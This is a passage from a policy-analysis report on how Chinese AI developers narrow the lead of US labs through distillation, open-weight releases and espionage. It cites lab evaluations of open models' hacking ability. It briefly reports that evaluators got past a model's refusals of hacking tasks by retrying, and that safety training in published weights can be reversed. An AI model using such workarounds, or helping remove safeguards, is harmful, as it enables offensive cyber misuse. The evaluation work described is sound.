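| Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Distillation into a small model preserves easy skills much better than hard ones. Factual knowledge also transfers poorly to small models. OpenAI distills its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they often do worse on tests that need a lot of recall.

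Size is a smaller obstacle for a very large model like Kimi K3. A large student has more trouble with tasks that take many steps. If it makes a mistake at step ten of a programming task, it may end up in a situation that none of the teacher's successful examples cover. It needs practice on its own attempts to learn to recover. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that distills therefore still has to build the practice environments and pay for the chips to run them.

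A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. With four attempts at each problem, it will get at least one right answer 97% of the time, and a developer that keeps only the correct answers can train the student on examples better than the teacher's usual work. The developer can also combine teachers with different strengths, or start with distillation and then improve the student with reinforcement learning. None of this helps with problems that every available teacher always fails, so the developer has to find out for itself what works on those, as the leader does.

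### Evidence that Chinese developers distill

Anthropic published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. It attributed the campaigns to them using technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign between April 22 and June 5. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compiles the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to its October report.

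| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills that Anthropic considers the target |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

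SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with all four companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to stress the problem. But when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is hard to explain as ordinary use, because ordinary customers don't all switch that fast.

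OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month. Its memo to a congressional committee, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had begun investigating soon after R1 came out. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service. It also reports that Google found similar attempts against Gemini.

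The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the American models each had used. The agencies said that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the extraction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

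According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to have contributed to the original V3 (December 2024) or R1 (January 2025). They may have helped with later updates, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough for the originals. Still, the list is poor evidence about the two releases that first brought DeepSeek close to the frontier.

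The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek would probably have paid little for that data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, four billion tokens would cost $40,000. The large saving comes from not having to build the teacher models. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for that, and no student model's training budget would include it.

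Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents. The researchers had nothing to gain by inventing the practice, so their papers are more convincing than a competitor's complaint. But most of the papers describe small models for narrow jobs, so they are weak evidence about how Chinese companies build their strongest models. The government documents encourage distillation in general, mainly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers,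 but contain no instruction to distill American models.

### How much capability distillation adds

None of these accounts measures the gain from distillation. Anthropic asserts that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, and the advisory refers to significantly shorter development times without estimating how much shorter. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because companies also do something on a large scale when each instance is inexpensive and helps only a little.

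An ideal experiment would train two copies of the same model with the same compute, one with the teacher's outputs and one without, and compare them on many held-out benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports an experiment close to this. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone and another on R1's outputs. The first scored 47.0% on AIME (mathematics) and 55.0% on GPQA (science), and the distilled copy scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of this size, distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning alone, by a much larger margin in mathematics than in science.

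Epoch AI estimates that a Qwen model distilled from R1 needed several times less training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. The large gap between the two tests is a reason not to generalize from either. R1 was also an unusually useful teacher model, because DeepSeek had access to all of its reasoning.

Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound for that case. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some tests. From these comparisons, one based on tokens and the other on parameters,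 Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, and probably less than tenfold.

A saving in compute can be converted into months. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a saving by a factor of s shortens the follower's lag by

ln s / ln 15 years

A threefold saving in compute is equivalent to almost five months. That would account for most of the unexplained part of Kimi K3's short lag, but it's more than the unexplained month or two for the average Chinese model, which corresponds to a saving of only 1.3 to 1.6 times. Distillation may save less in practice than in experiments, or Chinese developers may have less than the assumed tenth of the leader's compute, which would leave more for distillation to explain. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much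 on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The evidence is consistent with an effect somewhere between one and five months, and nothing published so far narrows that range much.

The volumes Anthropic reported are large enough to have a real effect in some cases but not all. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into another model takes about four billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, which works out to roughly 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.2 billion. Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 of its exchanges for grading, they would have covered just 3% of the responses it generated in training R1-Zero. But it could have graded more responses by training its own grader on Claude's scores, and it may have obtained much more data from OpenAI.

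*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (NSDPI, April 2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, proposed distilling various teacher models into newly trained ones and looking for telltale language in the results. Analysts could then estimate how closely a suspect model resembles each teacher. This would help identify distillation, but resemblance in style is a poor guide to how much ability the model gained from its teacher. A model can also pick up another's phrases from the web, which now contains a lot of AI-generated text.

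### Main reason, or one factor among several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

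The timing gives the official's claim little support. By SCSP's approximate reading of the ECI, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", near the end of that decline. The gap grew in the months for which the evidence of distillation is much better. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have grown even more in 2025. SCSP also cautions that benchmark data can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

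If distillation were the main cause, the heaviest users might also be expected to have the best models. In July 2026 Lambert ranked developers by their strongest model. Moonshot came third, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth, and MiniMax was not in the top eight. Alibaba had the most exchanges with Claude, followed by MiniMax and then Moonshot. The comparison is rough, since the counts cover different periods and only one teacher model, and Alibaba's campaign ended weeks before the ranking. But it suggests that something other than access to Claude explains the differences between these companies' models.

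Lambert, in Interconnects, infers from Kimi K3's quality that distillation contributed little to the model. Quality alone doesn't prove this, since training on Claude's answers would also raise K3's scores. Moonshot's original architecture doesn't prove it either, because a developer can train a model of any design on distilled data. Some of the better data that Moonshot credits for K3's efficiency may have come from American models.

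The release dates are better evidence for Lambert. The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but scaling01 notes that Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3. DeepSeek V3, a much smaller model, needed about 54 days for its main training run, so Fable 5's answers almost certainly came too late for K3's main run. Moonshot could still have used them in post-training, where a few weeks are enough to make a difference, and it could have used older Claude models throughout K3's development. The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed, but they are weak evidence about distillation in general.

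In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand mention several other explanations for K3's strength: a larger supply of chips, few customers to serve, a new Chinese market in training data, and teams of 200 or 300 people who all work on one model. Neither claims to know how much each matters. With so many plausible causes, it is easier to defend calling distillation one factor among several than calling it the main reason.

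### Does weak hacking show what Kimi K3 learned from?

K3 came close to the best American models on many general tests but did far worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so Claude's answers would contain very little of it. A model trained on those answers would learn Claude's programming skills but not its ability to write exploits. The American models were tested with the filters off, so their scores reflect skills that no one could have copied through distillation.

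The explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear without any distillation. Moonshot may have given K3 little practice at hacking. K3 was also more than seven months behind on FrontierMath, even though no filter stops customers from asking Claude about mathematics. Other Chinese models have done badly on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs, a task that is also permitted. These models are often weak at long, difficult tasks, and developing exploits is one of them.

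Another of The Decoder's figures points away from distillation. Britain's AISI estimated that open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025, and later put the gap at four to seven months. The later range matches its results for GLM-5.2's cyber skills. If filters keep hacking skills out of distilled data, progress in hacking must have come mostly from elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because older American models may have answered more hacking requests. A better test would compare K3 with American models on equally hard tasks in several subjects, including both subjects the filters block and subjects they allow. A consistently larger gap in the blocked subjects would be good evidence of distillation.

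### What would happen if American developers slowed down?

In 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for pacing the frontier, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. A common objection is that China would catch up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lag doesn't show whether it would. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. They then ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

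A simple model shows why the division matters. Let G be the score gap, h the points a year that a follower gains by its own efforts, and k the strength of copying. The follower's pace is then

h + kG

because there is more to copy when the leader is further ahead. If the leader gains g points a year, the gap settles where both move at the same speed, at G = (g − h)/k. The three followers below all start six points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, a stable gap in each case. The leader then slows to 7 points a year. The numbers are invented.

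| Follower | h | k | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely homegrown | 14 | 0 | Follower leads by 1 | Follower leads by 8 |
| Mixed | 8 | 1 | 1.6 | About 0 |
| Entirely dependent on copying | 0 | 2.33 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The homegrown follower takes the lead after about ten months. The copier stays five months behind throughout, even though its gap halves to three points, because the leader is now improving more slowly. The mixed follower catches up after nearly two years and then pulls ahead by only a point a year, since it has nothing left to copy.

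Blocking distillation makes a large difference to the mixed follower. If the leader slows to 7 points a year and also stops all copying, the follower gains just one point a year on it and takes six years to catch up. This supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's decision to single out distillation, which they think plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and preventing distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

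However, the division between homegrown and US-derived capability doesn't quite match the one in the model. tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips as US-derived, along with purchased training environments, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models. But smuggled chips keep working when American research slows, and so do American coding assistants such as Claude Code, which the advisory reports MiniMax used for its own software development. In a slowdown, these chips and assistants would behave more like homegrown inputs, whereas followers would run out of better models to distill. A follower could therefore get much of its ability from the United States and still overtake a leader that had slowed down.

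The true values of h and k are unknown. If distillation is worth one to five months, copying matters, but most Chinese progress comes from other sources. A long American slowdown would then probably let Chinese developers catch up. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks the fear of losing the race through pacing misreads China's capabilities. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to pace AI development, mainly because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack calls a research lead of a few months "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy most of it overnight.

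Parrack proposes using the slower pace to secure American laboratories. Better security would do little about distillation if companies kept selling access to their best models, because the slower pace would give followers more time to learn from each one. A company could instead delay releases or reserve its strongest models for selected customers. This would keep distillers from learning from those models, but the company would lose revenue that pays for the next one.

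## How quickly do open-weight models spread frontier capability?

An open-weight release gives others the finished model without the work that distillation takes. Publishing Kimi K3's weights doesn't bring Moonshot any closer to the frontier, but it gives everyone else with enough hardware a model only a few months behind the frontier. The lag between open and closed models is therefore roughly how far behind the rest of the world has to be in the models it can run.

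### What a release hands over

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them on private machines. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by trying again a few times, without needing to reverse the training.

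Licenses give developers only weak control over how others use open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the license. It also warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further on their own data.

The permanence has advantages too. A hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. But as Clark argues, most AI safety policy ideas assume that a few companies control the powerful models and that governments can act through those companies. A strong open-weight model undermines that assumption.

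### Three months, four months or longer

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months, or about 7 points on the ECI, behind the frontier since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months (six under its stricter rule) and 8 points (90% range 7 to 11).

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change in the average gap from three months to four as a slight widening. This is weak evidence of a trend because the first average covers 34 months and the second only five, and one strong release can shift a five-month average by weeks.

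Cloutier and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion, that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divide language model history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The benchmarks differ between eras. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months in the reasoning era, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months in the agent era.

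There are only three eras to compare, and the result depends on which model counts as the first of each. Cloutier and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 as the starting point for the agent era, and open models took six months to pass it. Epoch AI's scores show little change in the lag between the same two open models, each of which was between five and six months behind the first closed model to outscore it. So the time to catch up with the first model of each era may have halved without the general lag shrinking much.

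Slower releases by closed developers could also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, but long delays between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the release of Claude Fable 5.

### How far behind on hacking?

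AISI's July 2026 study measured how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, where it matters most that a release can't be undone. Each of its 70 tasks tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 need three to ten years of experience, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

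AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack that it later used for Kimi K3, allowing 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
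| Lag on the simulated network | Just under 7 months | At least 7 months |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per reliably solved narrow task | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not itself at the frontier, so its lag there was more than seven months.

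GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty on the narrow tasks. On the network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. As in the later test of Kimi K3, the networks had no active defenders.

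A full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, enough for 71 runs with V4 Pro. Extra attempts help an attacker if the model fails at random, but much less if it always gets stuck at the same step. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. More importantly, the study compared open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, so it doesn't cover Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Its results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match them.

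The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. Moonshot published K3's weights less than four months after the launch of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the 32-step attack. K3 also completed the attack in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, but much less reliably than the best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

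By October the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses a version of the ECI built for hacking skills. The result puts GLM-5.3 at or near the upper end of AISI's range, so the narrowing AISI found in July may not have continued. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they replaced, never did.

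An attacker doesn't always need the best model, though. According to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can use the months between a closed model's launch and the arrival of an open equivalent to find and fix such flaws.

### From the data center to a gaming PC

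Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. More people can run smaller models, but these reach the same capability later. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch's data from that month include a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, almost eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52.

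This is the latest estimate for consumer hardware on Epoch AI's list, and it predates the long agent tasks that developers now compete on. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The estimate also assumes that somebody keeps releasing strong small models.

### Who leads among open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them. The leading region changed twice in less than three years. Europe led at first because of the French company Mistral, and then Meta's Llama 3 put the United States ahead. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

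Adoption followed performance after a delay. On Arena, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, about eight months before China took the lead in downloads. By February 2026, developers who adapted an open model chose a Chinese one 70% of the time. Lambert and Brand explain that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption because users tend to pick the best open model.

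Most of this adoption is of models below the frontier, since those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had 942 million downloads, compared with about 208 million for all other Chinese developers together. Automated systems also inflate the counts by downloading the same files repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of people may download a model once.

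Usage data avoid some of these problems. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand figures for its ten most used open models each month. The Chinese share of those models' tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But after adjusting for model size and time since release, Lambert and Brand found unusually strong demand for two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and weak demand for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2.

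### Using, serving and building

A country without a frontier developer may want to use an open model, serve it to millions of people, or build the next one.

Open weights let a government use a model almost immediately. It can run Kimi K3 on its own servers, train it on local documents and keep every request inside the country. This requires some engineers and enough hardware to run one copy of the model.

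Serving millions of people takes far more chips. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, so K3, with 104 billion in use, needs roughly 2.1 × 10^11. Suppose ten million people each use 100,000 tokens a day through coding agents and similar tools, and each chip manages 100 trillion operations a second. The number of chips needed is

(10^7 × 10^5 × 2.1 × 10^11) / (86,400 × 10^14) ≈ 24,000

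where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about 12 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and demand at busy hours would raise the number. Moonshot itself had to stop taking subscribers when it ran out of capacity. A country with plenty of chips can therefore get more use out of a Chinese open model than its developer can. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day.

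To build the next model, a country needs training chips, data and experienced researchers. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers usually publish the weights without the training data or full code, so outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch. They can still improve it for much less than it cost to make. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank, cites a computing cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning, a twentieth of what DeepSeek spent on the final training of the V3 base model. With a free base model, a small company could afford to attempt something similar, but it would still depend on someone else for the next base model.

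### Does free competition starve the leader?

Leading companies fund new models partly with what they earn from current ones. If customers can get a model that is nearly as good for free, the leaders may have less to invest, and their lead could shrink for that reason alone. Taboga looks for signs of this in share prices around the releases of R1 and K3.

| Change in price | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
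|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as news that a strong model could be cheap to train and run, which meant the world might need fewer chips. K3 cost about as much as other frontier models, so it was mainly news that another company could compete at the same price. That hurt other Chinese developers more than the American leaders, which also sell finished products, computing capacity and contractual guarantees.

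Share prices can't prove this account. Both periods were during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these effects and treats the figures as descriptive.

Usage figures are more direct evidence about income. Total traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over the same period, traffic to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion. Their share of the total was 64% in January 2025 and still 62% a year after R1, but it fell to 23% over the next six months.

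Closed models can take a large share of spending with a small share of tokens. In 2025 closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open models $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23% of the tokens would bring in about 70% of the money. OpenRouter's figures also leave out the many customers who buy directly from developers. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, a sign of how much the industry was investing, rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

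Open models have taken a large part of a fast-growing market without yet reducing the money the leaders have to invest. One reason may be that OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, so they are usually selling something newer by the time an open model matches an old one. This protection would weaken if customers decided that older models were good enough. Taboga reports that one startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

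### Who decides whether weights stay open?

Developers can stop releasing weights or keep their strongest models closed. Meta built its reputation in AI on open Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba releases the weights of most Qwen models but not those of some of the strongest, including Qwen3-Max. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before its closed model GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on the ECI.

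One company's decision to withhold a model's weights has a limited effect, because another company can release an equally strong model. Özcan and colleagues note that there is no common standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. How quickly capability spreads therefore depends mostly on the least cautious developer able to build a strong model.

Moonshot told reporters that it had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data because it didn't want the model's open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. The precautions cut the odds of success by a little more than half, but the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Someone with the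 weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

Beijing has generally encouraged open models. State media praised Kimi K3's release, and Taboga describes public investment funds and vouchers that make computing power cheaper for Chinese AI companies. But in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment. The controls could restrict open releases if a general model with those skills counts as such a tool, because publishing its weights exports it to every country.

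The US government's position is also mixed. In July 2025 a senior White House adviser expressed support for American leadership in open-weight AI. A bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and other adversaries, with some exceptions, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. In July 2026, Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, signed an open letter defending open weights. According to Taboga, a blanket ban on Chinese models would take away cheap models, weaken competition and slow adoption.

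The American bill would limit the US government's use of Chinese models but wouldn't slow their spread elsewhere. If Beijing stopped new releases, the effect would be much larger, because Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models. Everyone could keep using the models already published, but countries that depend on open weights would fall steadily further behind unless American or European developers filled the gap.

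## How much can espionage shorten a lead?

If developers stopped publishing weights, a follower could still try to steal them. A thief might also take the methods and code behind a model, or the designs of the chips and data centers that trained it. Employees who change jobs also carry knowledge with them, mostly legally. By December 2026, thefts of code and designs were well documented, but no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

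### What each kind of theft is worth

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND, that someone who steals the weights of a finished model can run it and train it further without doing any research first. Suppose a follower is eight months behind, progresses at the leader's pace, and steals the leader's best model on the day it is finished. The follower's lag drops to zero, then grows by a day every day as the leader moves on. After eight months, the follower's own models reach the level of the stolen one, and the lag is eight months again. The theft halves the average lag during that time and is worth little afterwards.

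A skilled thief could extend the benefit of stealing a model. Reinforcement learning can cost far less than training a base model, so a follower could improve a stolen model cheaply. The follower could also use the stolen model as a teacher for distillation, without risking a ban and with access to the token probabilities that customers usually can't see. A thief also doesn't have to wait for a model's launch, which can come weeks after the developer's staff start using it.

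Stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains from then on, though they don't provide a model themselves. A secret method that doubles efficiency is worth about three months, by the same conversion from compute to months as for distillation. The benefit lasts until the follower would have discovered the method or read about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this period the method's shelf life and think it ranges from weeks to years. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, so stealing OpenAI's method on launch day would have saved DeepSeek four months at most.

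The RAND report warns that such thefts could compress years of AI progress, though it doesn't estimate the effect of any particular theft. A gain of years seems too high for today's Chinese developers. Their average lag is no longer than their smaller supply of compute would predict, so their algorithms don't appear to be far behind. Stealing methods would help them little unless an American company has recently made a large advance and kept it secret.

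Stolen chip designs take a long time to become useful, because the thief needs a factory that can make the chips. The software that runs a data center is useful sooner. If stolen software let a follower use 40% of its chips' maximum speed instead of 30%, the follower would gain a third more computing power, which would shorten the lead by a little over a month.

People who change employers can take methods with them without taking any files. They also know which experiments failed, so their new employer needn't repeat them. But many of these moves are between American companies and don't affect the lead over China. *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, had admitted in writing to stealing secrets to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI,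 accusing it of targeting employees who knew xAI's source code and how xAI launched its data centers so fast, according to *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Claims Journal, 2025).

| What the follower gets | Months off the lag | How long it lasts | What else the follower needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model | All of them at first | Fades over about as many months as the original lag | Chips to run the model |
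| A method that doubles efficiency | About 3 | Until the follower would have had it anyway | Training chips, data, engineers |
| Better data-center software | About 1 | Until the follower's own software is as good | Chips |
| Chip designs | None at first | Possibly years | An advanced chip factory |
| Experienced staff | Depends on what they know | As long as their knowledge is current | Training chips, data |

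### The Ding case

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

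During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he quit.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. A jury convicted him of all 14 in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

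On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities in the group of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

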